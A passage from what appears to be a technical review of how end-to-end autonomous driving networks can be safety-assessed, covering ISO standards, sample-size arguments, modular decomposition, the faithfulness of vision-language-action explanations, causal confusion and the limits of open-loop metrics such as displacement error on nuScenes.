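They also counted 75 software techniques in the standard, of which 34 apply to units and 41 to the architecture. About 40% of the unit-level techniques do not carry over to a learned component, because they make sense only for written code. An example is the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Some carry over directly, such as fault injection, in which testers break links in a network or change its weights to see what happens. The rest need adapting, such as walkthroughs, in which people go through a design step by step.

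This count assumed that programmers write the architecture and that learning fills in only the units, so it doesn't cover end-to-end networks, which would presumably do worse. Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 follow-up lists 83 methods. Eleven concern testing how components work together, which has little meaning inside a single network. Another ten deal with detecting and handling errors, and developers could still apply many of those to programs placed around the network.

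*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a white paper from the University of York and the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, leaves end-to-end systems for later. It groups them with artificial general intelligence as a source of open issues that need much more research and public debate. The paper does not conclude that end-to-end driving is unsafe, but it leaves developers of such systems without guidance.

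The newer standards still allocate requirements to parts. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a component that estimates a battery's charge, describes how ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the ISO 26262 development cycle. Engineers break down the safety requirements and allocate the AI-related ones to the AI system. ISO/TS 5083 treats AI algorithms as software components, according to Chen and colleagues. A developer could presumably name a whole driving network as the AI system, but the network would then receive the whole safety goal, and the scheme would not help divide it.

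Developers of modular systems face a similar gap. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the vehicle's risk target into performance figures for the AI component. ISO 21448 recommends doing this for level 3 and above but is vague about how.

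### The sample-size argument

Salay and colleagues' second objection was that an end-to-end system may need exponentially more training data than one with a programmed architecture. They took this from *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, by the Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016).

The Mobileye argument begins with the fact that testing a system as a whole takes a number of random cases proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted failure rate. This is why the invented shuttle needed 3,000 clean runs to support a failure rate below one in 1,000. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider this testing requirement unavoidable for an end-to-end system. They expect training to need several orders of magnitude more examples than testing, but do not prove it.

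A system with components can avoid the limit if a crash requires several things to go wrong at once. Let $g$ be a collision with another vehicle, and let $z_1,\dots,z_T$ be events that must all happen for the collision to occur. For example, the camera misses the vehicle, the radar misses it, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. Suppose the earlier events raise the probability of each later one by a factor of at most $c$. Then
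$$P[g]\ \le\ c^{T}\prod_{t=1}^{T}P[z_t]$$
If there are three events, each with a probability of one in a million, and $c = 1.1$, the bound is about $1.3\times10^{-18}$. Testers can check each event separately with millions of examples, whereas testing the combination directly would take around $10^{18}$ examples.

To cover the whole car, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add up the bounds for the different kinds of accident, double the total, and add the chance that the car fails even though every component worked. They give the example of a tyre suddenly exploding, and assume that the chance of such failures is close to zero.

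The weak point is $c$, because measuring it is about as hard as testing the whole system. To confirm that the radar's miss rate stays near one in a million when the camera has missed a vehicle, testers would need nearly three million camera misses. At one camera miss per million vehicles, they would have to encounter nearly three trillion vehicles. The saving in data therefore comes from an engineering judgement that cameras and radars fail for different reasons, which may be a good judgement but is not one the test data can confirm.

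Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that a vehicle in a dangerous position is no harder to detect than any other. They reason that such a vehicle is close, and that unusual vehicles are more likely to be at the roadside than directly ahead. But Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar software sometimes has trouble telling stationary objects from the background, even though a stationary car in the lane ahead is among the most dangerous objects on a motorway.

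### What the scaling results change

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, provided measurements missing from the 2016 argument, of how driving networks improve with data. They trained a network with 18.4 million weights on between 16 and 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's driving recordings. The network predicts a path for the next three seconds from a camera image, the car's current motion and a navigation command. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error at the end of the path only slightly, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres.

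They fitted a curve to these results to estimate how much more data further gains would take:

| Further reduction in error | Additional driving data |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 hours |
| 3% | About 29,000 hours |
| 5% | About 273,000 hours |

These estimates may be too low. When the team extrapolated from a curve fitted to the smaller datasets, they predicted that 4,793 hours would give the accuracy that actually took 8,192.

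But a larger network, with 31.5 million weights, reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours, 63% fewer. The amount of data that end-to-end learning needs therefore varies with the size of the network. It also depends on what the network learns from each recording. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that additional data helps more when a network also learns to predict how the scene will develop, instead of learning only from the driver's actions.

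A smaller path error does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. Naumann and colleagues also ran their networks in a simulator, on two motorway scenarios with little traffic. The distance the car covered before leaving the drivable area levelled off at around one kilometre once the training data reached 256 hours. The plateau may be specific to their set-up. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites another scaling study, by Baniodeh and colleagues, in which scores on recordings and in simulation agreed more closely.

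Naumann and colleagues did not train a modular pipeline on the same data for comparison, so their results cannot show whether end-to-end training needs exponentially more data. Their results also do not affect the claim about testing, because demonstrating a given failure rate takes just as many random test cases even if the network learned from fewer examples.

Learning theorists have studied a related question, which is how seeing the intermediate steps affects learning in models that reason in steps. According to *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), a learner that sees only final answers needs a number of examples that grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. If it also sees the intermediate steps, the number does not grow with the length of the chain. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) restates a proof that proportional growth is sometimes unavoidable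 with final answers alone, and notes that learning from them can be computationally hard even when each step is easy to learn. However, *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a task that takes no examples to learn as a whole, although its single step takes many.

These results concern the number of reasoning steps, while Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's 2016 argument concerns the number of failures that must coincide, so the results do not refute it. But if they carry over to driving, the penalty for end-to-end training is proportional rather than exponential, and labels for the intermediate steps can remove it. A developer can provide such labels without separating the modules, as UniAD's designers did.

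### Weaknesses of the modular decomposition

The case against end-to-end networks rests on the assumption that decomposition works for modular pipelines. Werling and colleagues give a simplified example where it works very well. A camera, a lidar and a radar watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about $1.1\times10^{-5}$. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data.

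Now suppose that half of the second sensor's misses coincide with misses by the third, perhaps because both have trouble detecting people who are standing still. Those two sensors then fail together about once in 1,000 encounters, so the car's failure rate is roughly 90 times the estimate and nearly all of the hundredfold saving is lost. The 1,000 encounters could hardly have revealed the problem, since they contained only three misses in total.

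To guard against this, Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's performance separately for each hazardous scenario, use a network of conditional probabilities to represent influences the sensors share, and train the sensors' software on separate datasets. But engineers can only include the shared influences they have thought of or found in experiments.

ISO 26262 also limits the benefit of redundancy more than the arithmetic does. It lets developers build redundant channels with less rigour only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself. No camera, lidar or radar detects every pedestrian, so Werling and colleagues conclude that each channel must keep its original level of rigour.

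Interfaces are another weak point, because two components can each meet their requirements and still fail together. Suppose a detector must report a pedestrian's position to within 50 centimetres, ten times a second. It places a woman standing at the kerb 25 centimetres too far left in one image and 25 centimetres too far right in the next. Both reports are within the limit, but together they imply that she is moving sideways at 5 metres per second. A prediction program that passed its tests on accurate positions may then forecast that she is about to run into the road, and the car brakes hard unnecessarily.

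Burton and McDermid call this kind of failure systemic because it comes from how components interact with each other or with their surroundings. They argue that traditional methods, which trace the effects of individual faults, cannot reliably predict such failures in complex systems. If they are right, a modular design is not enough to make the safety argument sound.

Joint training can remove some interface errors. A prediction module trained on the positions the detector actually reports can learn to ignore the jitter in them. Developers could get the same benefit by retraining only the prediction module on the detector's output, but joint training also adjusts the detector so that it preserves the information later modules need.

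When modules are trained jointly, each module's score is weaker evidence of how the car will behave. A later module may learn to compensate for an earlier one's mistakes, so a detector that misses 7% of pedestrians might belong to a car that stops for nearly all of them. A car might also fail to stop for pedestrians that its detector has found. Engineers would have to re-establish how the detector's score relates to the car's behaviour after each round of joint training.

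### What developers can still divide

Salay and colleagues are right that a pure end-to-end network has no units to which engineers can assign shares of a safety goal. Its developers also cannot multiply the failure rates of redundant parts, because they cannot measure those rates separately. Some quantitative decomposition is still possible, however, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua claim too much on this point. Their $1/\varepsilon$ limit applies when testers draw cases at random from ordinary driving. Testers can instead stage dangerous cases and separately measure how often such cases occur on the road.

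The example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues has two factors. The first, the number of objects per kilometre, describes the road and doesn't depend on the car's design. The second is the chance that the car hits an object it approaches, which testers can measure without looking inside the network. The developer of an end-to-end network would need about 16,000 complete approaches on a track or in a realistic simulator, which is expensive, but much less so than driving 2.3 million kilometres.

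This method covers only the dangers somebody has listed. A network that stops for every object might still swerve at an unusual shadow on an empty road, and staged approaches to objects would not reveal it. Modular pipelines can also fail in unexpected ways, but engineers who understand how the components work are more likely to predict which combinations of conditions will cause trouble. For black-box systems, Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest that brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for rare combinations.

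Retraining an end-to-end network also requires more retesting. The count of objects on the road remains valid, but the developer has to repeat the driving tests for every hazard, because any change to the weights could affect any behaviour. The developer of a modular system who retrains only the detector can rescore it on stored images and keep the evidence about the brakes. The evidence about prediction and planning may also remain valid, depending on how well the interface requirements capture what those programs need.

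Developers can also divide the vehicle's driving system into separate channels instead of dividing the network. In Werling and colleagues' example architecture, three sensor channels can trigger emergency braking if the channel that normally drives the car does not respond sufficiently, so the driving channel is not safety-critical. An end-to-end network could replace that channel. The safety argument for emergency braking would then depend mainly on the sensor channels and on whether they fail independently.

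## Intermediate outputs and explanations as evidence

Many end-to-end networks produce more than a path. UniAD also outputs objects and a road map, some networks can display attention maps (pictures of which parts of an image received the most weight), and vision-language-action models output sentences about why the car is slowing down. If these outputs show how the network chooses a path, engineers could set requirements for them and test them much as they would test the separate components that an end-to-end network lacks.

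### Accuracy and faithfulness

An intermediate output is accurate if it correctly describes the scene, and faithful if it reflects what caused the network's action. If a network draws a correct box around a cyclist and then steers into the cyclist, the box is accurate and would pass a detection test, but it may not have influenced the path.

In a modular pipeline, the object list is the planner's only information about a cyclist. If the list is right and the car still hits the cyclist, the fault must lie in a later program. This inference can fail for a jointly trained network, because one set of weights can turn its learned vectors into bounding boxes while another turns the same vectors into a path. The network may be trained to match the boxes to human labels and the path to a human driver's without any check that the path depends on the boxes.

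An output can also be faithful but inaccurate. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran Alpamayo 1.5, an open vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, on an empty suburban road in a simulator. Its text described speed bumps and animals that were not there, and the car did not finish the route in any of the four trials. When the team replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate, the car finished every time, so the false text was part of what had held it back.

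Faithful reasoning also differs from functional reasoning, which improves the driving (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, 2026). NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that a model trained to give reasons left the road in 11% of 75 difficult simulated scenarios, compared with 17% for a model trained only on paths. But training a network to produce reasons could improve its representation of the scene even if the text does not affect its path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some networks produce both outputs from the same visual features, with no explicit link between the text and the path.

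### Causal confusion

A network trained by imitation can learn to rely on the wrong cue, because recordings of driving don't identify what caused the driver's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the driver almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on. When it drives by itself, nobody brakes first, so the light stays off and the car does not stop for a pedestrian. If the same network is trained with the dashboard covered, it has to learn to brake for the pedestrian. If the first network also output boxes around the pedestrians it detected, it could box every pedestrian correctly and still never brake for any of them.

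*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the example in probabilities:
$$P(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})\approx 1,\qquad P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=P(\text{brake})\ll 1$$
The first probability is close to 1 because the driver in the recordings is almost always braking when the light is on. In the second, $do$ means that someone switches the light on by hand, which does not make the driver brake, so the probability of braking stays at its usual low value.

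De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the brake light thought experiment on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. For each, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without information about the expert's previous move. In the games, this information was a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings with almost no error. But when the networks controlled the task, those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the number played worse than the one without it, even though it predicted the expert's moves more accurately.

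De Haan and colleagues also cite driving results that Dequan Wang's team obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that did not, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. (Scores on recorded driving can reward this habit of copying the car's own motion.)

### How an intervention test works

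Engineers can test what a network's planned path depends on by changing something inside the network, which is called an intervention test. They run the network on a recorded scene and save the path, then change one thing the planner reads, such as the learned vector for a cyclist, and recompute the path with everything else unchanged. Erasing the cyclist's box from the display would not be a test, because the planner does not read the display. For an attention map, they can mask the highlighted part of the image and compare the effect with that of masking an equally large area elsewhere.

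Either result can be misread. If the path stays the same, the planner may still have detected the cyclist in another way, for instance directly from the image features. If the path changes, the network may only have reacted to an unfamiliar input. Testers therefore also make changes that should not matter and check that the path barely moves. They have to repeat the test after retraining, because retraining can rearrange the internal features.

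De Haan and colleagues also used interventions as a remedy. In Pong, they compressed each screen into 30 numbers, trained one network to play using any subset of them, and looked for the subset that scored best. That subset included the ball and the paddles but left out the number in the corner of the screen. They did not try this on realistic driving, where the causes are harder to separate.

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber compared interventions with a simpler check of whether a model's text agrees with the car's speed. They ran the tests in the CARLA simulator. For ORION, a research model trained on CARLA data, the text and speed agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation and the distance. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car, partly because the model braked early and its text still called for braking when the car was barely moving.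 By this check, ORION's explanations look more faithful.

The interventions pointed the other way. As a control, the team first reinserted each model's own text, which changed nothing. They then took a text from a moment when ORION had braked and inserted it, in three versions, throughout a different drive:

| Text inserted | Average change in ORION's planned distance over 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| The original text | −0.44 metres |
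| The same words in random order | −0.43 metres |
| The word "depicts", repeated | −0.85 metres |

ORION's path responded to the text but not to its meaning. The text and the driving probably agreed because both depended on the same images. The meaning did affect Alpamayo 1.5's path. On an empty road, inserting text about a pedestrian shortened the planned distance over two seconds by 0.35 metres, while text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. After 5.9 seconds of driving with text about a nonexistent car, the vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

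### The argument that explanations make a network assessable

If explanations are to replace the missing components, an assessor should be able to judge the driving by reading them. That takes four premises:

1. The explanation is true of the scene.
2. The car does what the explanation describes.
3. The explanation helps to determine what the car does.
4. Driving that meets these conditions is safe, even in rare situations.

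In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5. They called an explanation reliable if it fitted the images, proposed a safe manoeuvre and was logically coherent. Fifty failed this test, and 43 of those included something the images did not support, such as a "lead vehicle" that was actually in the next lane. Of the 75 explanations that mentioned lane keeping, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 that mentioned a lane change. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these rates do not represent everyday driving.

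The path did not match 26 of the 100 reliable explanations, so only 74 of the original 150 were both reliable and matched by the path.

NVIDIA had tried to improve this match with a consistency reward during reinforcement learning. A program converts the planned path into simple actions, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and extracts the intended action from the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in both steering and speed. It is 0 if they do not, or if the program cannot interpret the text. NVIDIA added this reward and others in stages to a small version of Alpamayo-R1, the forerunner of Alpamayo 1.5:

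| Training | Quality of reasoning (0 to 5) | Consistency with path (0 to 1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding good reasoning alone improved the explanations, but they matched the driving less often. The consistency reward fixed the mismatch but did not reduce close encounters, which fell substantially only when NVIDIA added a reward for safety. The consistency reward also cannot show whether the network derived its path from the text or chose the path first and then described it. More generally, Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

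In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), at the Korean university KAIST, found a much worse match between text and path for steering. When Alpamayo 1.5's text stated that the car would move left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give. For AutoVLA, a research model, the two matched in 187 of 202. But the test may understate how often Alpamayo's text and path match, because it depends on which side the path ends on. Yu and colleagues describe a "nudge left" on a road that bends to the right, where the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading although the car had moved left within its lane. Some of Alpamayo's 84 apparent contradictions may be small nudges on bends.

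Manalu and colleagues then used recordings from real roads to test whether a model's text affects its path. They changed the decision in the text, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left", and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by rewording alone, then divided the result by the movement caused by blanking the cameras. In Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning had 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. In AutoVLA and ORION, it had about 3% on average, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about 16%. Those two models apparently need some text in the usual place, but its content has little effect.

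Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text moved the path almost no further than rewording the text did. This suggests that a false explanation can mislead the model, but that the model can usually produce much the same path with no explanation. Foutter and colleagues' 200-scene comparison of Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning is consistent with this. The paths often improved even where a human annotator found the explanations unchanged or worse.

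Nguyen and colleagues found that the text plays a larger role. They regard their figures as upper bounds because CARLA's images look unlike the real recordings NVIDIA used to train Alpamayo, and weaker vision probably lets the text influence the path more.

When a model's explanation strongly influences its driving, errors in the text also affect the driving. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted text stating that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Alpamayo 1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when they did not alter its text. When the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane, the false text led to a collision in three of four trials. It had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane. A developer who makes explanations more faithful therefore also has to make them more accurate, or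 limit how much they can influence the path.

The explanations are least dependable in rare situations. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 real driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's text responded appropriately to about 17% of the hazards and its path to about 15%. The text and path both responded, and were consistent with each other, for only about 5%. In one scene with an added cyclist, the car would yield according to the text, but the path steered without slowing down, much like the example of the correct box. The percentages are rough because the images were artificial and another AI model graded the responses.

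Even a reliable explanation that matches the path does not guarantee safe driving. Yu and colleagues judged two of the 74 paths with such explanations in their sample unsafe. A sentence like "nudge left to pass the parked van" doesn't specify how far or how fast to move, which can determine whether the car hits the van. Two in 74 is far above the failure rate of one in 1,000 that was too high for the invented shuttle.

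### Uses in debugging, warning and crash investigation

Explanations can help with debugging even if they are sometimes wrong. When Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck on the empty road, its text described imaginary obstacles, and replacing the text confirmed that these obstacles were part of the problem. An engineer would then know to investigate why the model reports speed bumps, rather than adjust how it brakes. With PilotNet, the engineer would have had only a steering value to examine.

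A mismatch between the text and the path can also be a sign that the path is unsafe. Among Yu and colleagues' reliable explanations, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. Their best automatic monitor used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which received the text, the path and the path's position relative to the lane. It flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. People had already removed the unreliable explanations before this test, which nobody could do in a moving car.

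Sudden changes in the explanation may be informative too. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) degraded Alpamayo-R1's sensor data in eight ways, producing 15,968 test samples. The path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. This does not show that the explanation controlled the path, since the degraded images could have changed both. But changes in the explanation can still be a useful warning if they accompany danger, even if the explanation does not reflect how the model chose the path.

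After a crash, investigators can use a log of intermediate outputs to decide where to start. If the network never drew a box around the cyclist, they might begin with detection. If it drew one but did not brake, they might begin with how the planner uses detections. To establish the cause, they would need to replay the recorded sensor data through the network with the same weights and change the scene. Manalu and colleagues have shown that this is feasible. When a model's explanation gave an object as a reason, they edited that object out of the camera images. The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing objects, but the new paths did not always match the manoeuvres that the explanations described.

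## Scores on recorded driving

Open-loop evaluation scores a network on recordings of human driving. The network receives the sensor data from one recorded moment and plans a path, and a program compares the plan with what happened next in the recording. The network's next input also comes from a recording, so its decisions never change what it sees. These tests need no car and no reactive simulator, and a computer can repeat them exactly after every retraining. They also work on any network that outputs a path, including one with no components or intermediate outputs to test.

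### Displacement error and collision rate

The most common measure is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's. If $p_k$ is the human's position at the $k$-th of $K$ set times and $\hat p_k$ is the planned position, the average and final displacement errors are
$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat p_k-p_k\rVert,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat p_K-p_K\rVert.$$
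Papers often call them L2 errors, after the mathematical name for straight-line distance.

Neither formula accounts for what is in the road. For example, suppose a human driver passes a parked car at 5 metres per second. The driver's car is 1.8 metres wide and its centre passes 1.5 metres from the side of the parked car, which leaves a gap of 0.6 metres. Path A keeps the driver's speed but drifts towards the parked car. Path B follows the driver's line at 4 metres per second.

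| Time | Error of path A | Error of path B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.3 m | 1 m |
| 2 seconds (driver beside the parked car) | 0.7 m | 2 m |
| 3 seconds | 0.5 m | 3 m |
| Average (ADE) | 0.5 m | 2 m |

Path A has a quarter of path B's average error and a sixth of its final error, but only path B is safe. At 2 seconds on path A, the vehicle's centre is 0.8 metres from the parked car. Half the vehicle's width is 0.9 metres, so it hits the car.

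Researchers add a collision rate to catch paths like A. For each of $N$ scenes, a program places a car-sized box at every planned point and checks whether it overlaps $O_k$, the space that other road users occupied at that moment in the recording. The collision rate is the fraction of scenes with at least one overlap:
$$\text{collision rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{box}(\hat p^{\,i}_k)\text{ overlaps }O^{\,i}_k\text{ for some }k\big]$$
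The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if there is an overlap and 0 otherwise.

This works for the parked car but less well for moving traffic, which follows its recorded course whatever the network plans. If path B slowed sharply for a child at the kerb, a car recorded close behind the human driver would run into the back of the network's car, and the program would count a collision that a real driver might have avoided by braking. The program can also miss collisions, because points in the widely used nuScenes dataset are half a second apart. At 15 metres per second, the centres of successive boxes are 7.5 metres apart, so a car 4.5 metres long leaves gaps of 3 metres in which the program would not register a pedestrian.

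Scores also depend on how they are calculated. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, found that the usual program divided the ground into squares half a metre wide, which made objects look bigger than they were. About 2% of the human drivers' own paths registered as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything. Displacement figures from different papers may not be comparable. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) notes that the official code for two well-known networks, ST-P3 and VAD, calculates both measures differently from UniAD's. A "3-second error" can mean the error at 3 seconds or the average of all points up to then. If the error grows by 0.2 metres every half-second, the error at 3 seconds is 1.2 metres and the average is 0.7 metres.

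### Compounding error

Even a perfect measure of each plan would not show what happens when the car follows it. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total penalty for an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as
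$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$
where $\pi$ is the network's policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert's. $J$ is the expected total penalty over a drive of $T$ steps, with a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations the expert gets into.

Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and chooses wrongly once in 10,000 recorded moments. On recordings of a one-minute drive (600 steps), it would make 0.06 mistakes on average. When the network drives the car itself, the bound allows the equivalent of up to 36 extra completely bad steps.

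The square comes from cases where the car never recovers from its first mistake and every later step goes wrong. In this example, the chance of a mistake within the minute is about 6%, and on average half the minute, or 300 steps, remains after the first one. That makes an average of about 18 bad steps per drive. Doubling the drive to two minutes nearly doubles both the chance of a mistake and the time left after it, so the average rises to about 70.

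Tests on recorded driving cannot measure this growth, because every recorded moment puts the car back where the human driver was. The network in the example scores 0.06 mistakes per recorded minute whether it would recover from each mistake on the road or crash.

The bound is a worst case. Ross and colleagues also show that if an expert who took over after any single mistake could limit the extra cost to $u$, the total extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u=5$ in the example, that is 0.3 instead of 36. But $\varepsilon$ must now be the error rate in situations that the network itself gets into, and finding those situations requires letting it drive. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, lets the network drive, asks the expert what it should have done at each step, and retrains it on all the answers.

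Later papers reach different conclusions about how fast an imitator's errors grow. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that learning from recordings alone can keep the growth linear in the number of steps if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Their result requires a training loss based on the logarithm of the probability given to the expert's action, a single policy shared across all time steps, and a network that can represent the expert's policy exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that such results do not carry over to continuous actions such as steering angles, which an imitator can approach but not match exactly. They constructed control problems in which disturbances die away by themselves, yet the errors of any smooth, deterministic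 imitator grow exponentially with the number of steps. Committing to several actions at a time, or learning from more varied demonstrations, can avoid this. These theorems do not predict how far a particular car will drift, but they rule out a general guarantee that a network with a low error on recordings will drive well.

### Offline error and driving quality

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how closely a network's error on recorded driving is related to how well it drives. They trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator, varying the network depth, the training method and the amount of data (from 0.2 to 80 hours). An automated expert controlled the throttle and brake. At several stages of training, they measured each network's steering error on recordings and ran it on 25 trips. Their main results come from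 a town and weather not used in training, and include only the half with the lowest error on the recordings.

The absolute correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Dropping the worse half of the networks probably lowered this figure, since correlations tend to shrink when the range narrows. But developers mostly choose between fairly good networks, so the narrower comparison is more useful to them. Codevilla and colleagues also picked out two networks with similar errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way.

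The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate steering disturbances and the expert's recovery from them, and to 0.77 when they included views from side cameras. This fits the theory of compounding error, because both changes test the network away from the expert's usual position. A different metric, the number of moments when the steering was off by more than a tenth of the expert's value, gave a correlation of 0.64 even with ordinary recordings. In 12 comparisons, this count identified the best driver ten times, while squared error did so six times.

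These improvements shrank in harder conditions. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared 82 versions of a more capable network on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They scored the driving by how much of the route the car completed, with deductions for collisions and other infractions. The threshold count had a correlation of 0.56 with this score. Their own measure, which gives more weight to errors made when the network is uncertain, reached 0.69. They estimated uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its answers varied. They also tuned how the measure combines different errors, so its correlation may be lower on other networks.

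Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found no reliable link between displacement error and driving score in simulation across seven published networks. UniAD had the lowest displacement error, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst driving score. Seven networks are too few to rule out a link, but they are enough to show that ranking networks by displacement error can be badly wrong.

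### Driving without cameras on nuScenes

While Codevilla and colleagues worked in simulation, many developers ranked their networks on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. Zhai and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, tested what these rankings measured by building a network that received no data about the car's surroundings. Its 21 inputs were the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network had three layers and about 283,000 weights, roughly as many as PilotNet.

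This blind network's average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, which uses cameras. Its collision rate was higher, 0.19% against 0.14%, but Zhai and colleagues note that the difference amounts to two or three of 4,819 test samples. The command contained part of the answer, because the program set it to "left" or "right" if the human driver moved more than 2 metres to that side in the next three seconds. Even without the command, the network's error was 0.35 metres. Zhai and colleagues called the network "an impractical toy" and meant it as a criticism of the test.

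Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, took the criticism further. "Ego status" means the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn. They removed past positions from the blind network's inputs, measured every network with the same code, and added a new measure of how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road:

| Network | Average error | Collision rate | Road-edge rate |
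|---|---|---|---|
| Carry straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Blind network with ego status | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with ego status, cameras blanked | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

Blanking VAD's cameras reduced its object-detection score to zero but added only 9 centimetres to its path error. Feeding it half the true speed, with the cameras working, raised the error to 3.19 metres. VAD without ego status did worse than driving straight ahead. The main reason is that the human driver went straight in 73.9% of the data. A network can therefore score well by continuing whatever the car is already doing, which is a form of causal confusion.

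The average also obscured a benefit of teaching a network to recognise the road layout. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera network to do this as well as plan. Its collision rate over three seconds fell from 4.84% to 2.05% in turns but rose from 0.92% to 2.20% on straight roads. Because turns made up only about 13% of the test, the overall rate got worse, and a developer who looked only at that rate would have discarded the change.

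Optimising one measure can also worsen another. UniAD's optional last step, which shifts the planned path away from obstacles, reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the road-edge rate from 1.72% to 7.83%. A planner can achieve a low road-edge rate by barely moving the car. When Li and colleagues gave VAD input indicating that the car was stationary, it planned almost no movement, and its road-edge rate was only 1.23%.

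### The NAVSIM score

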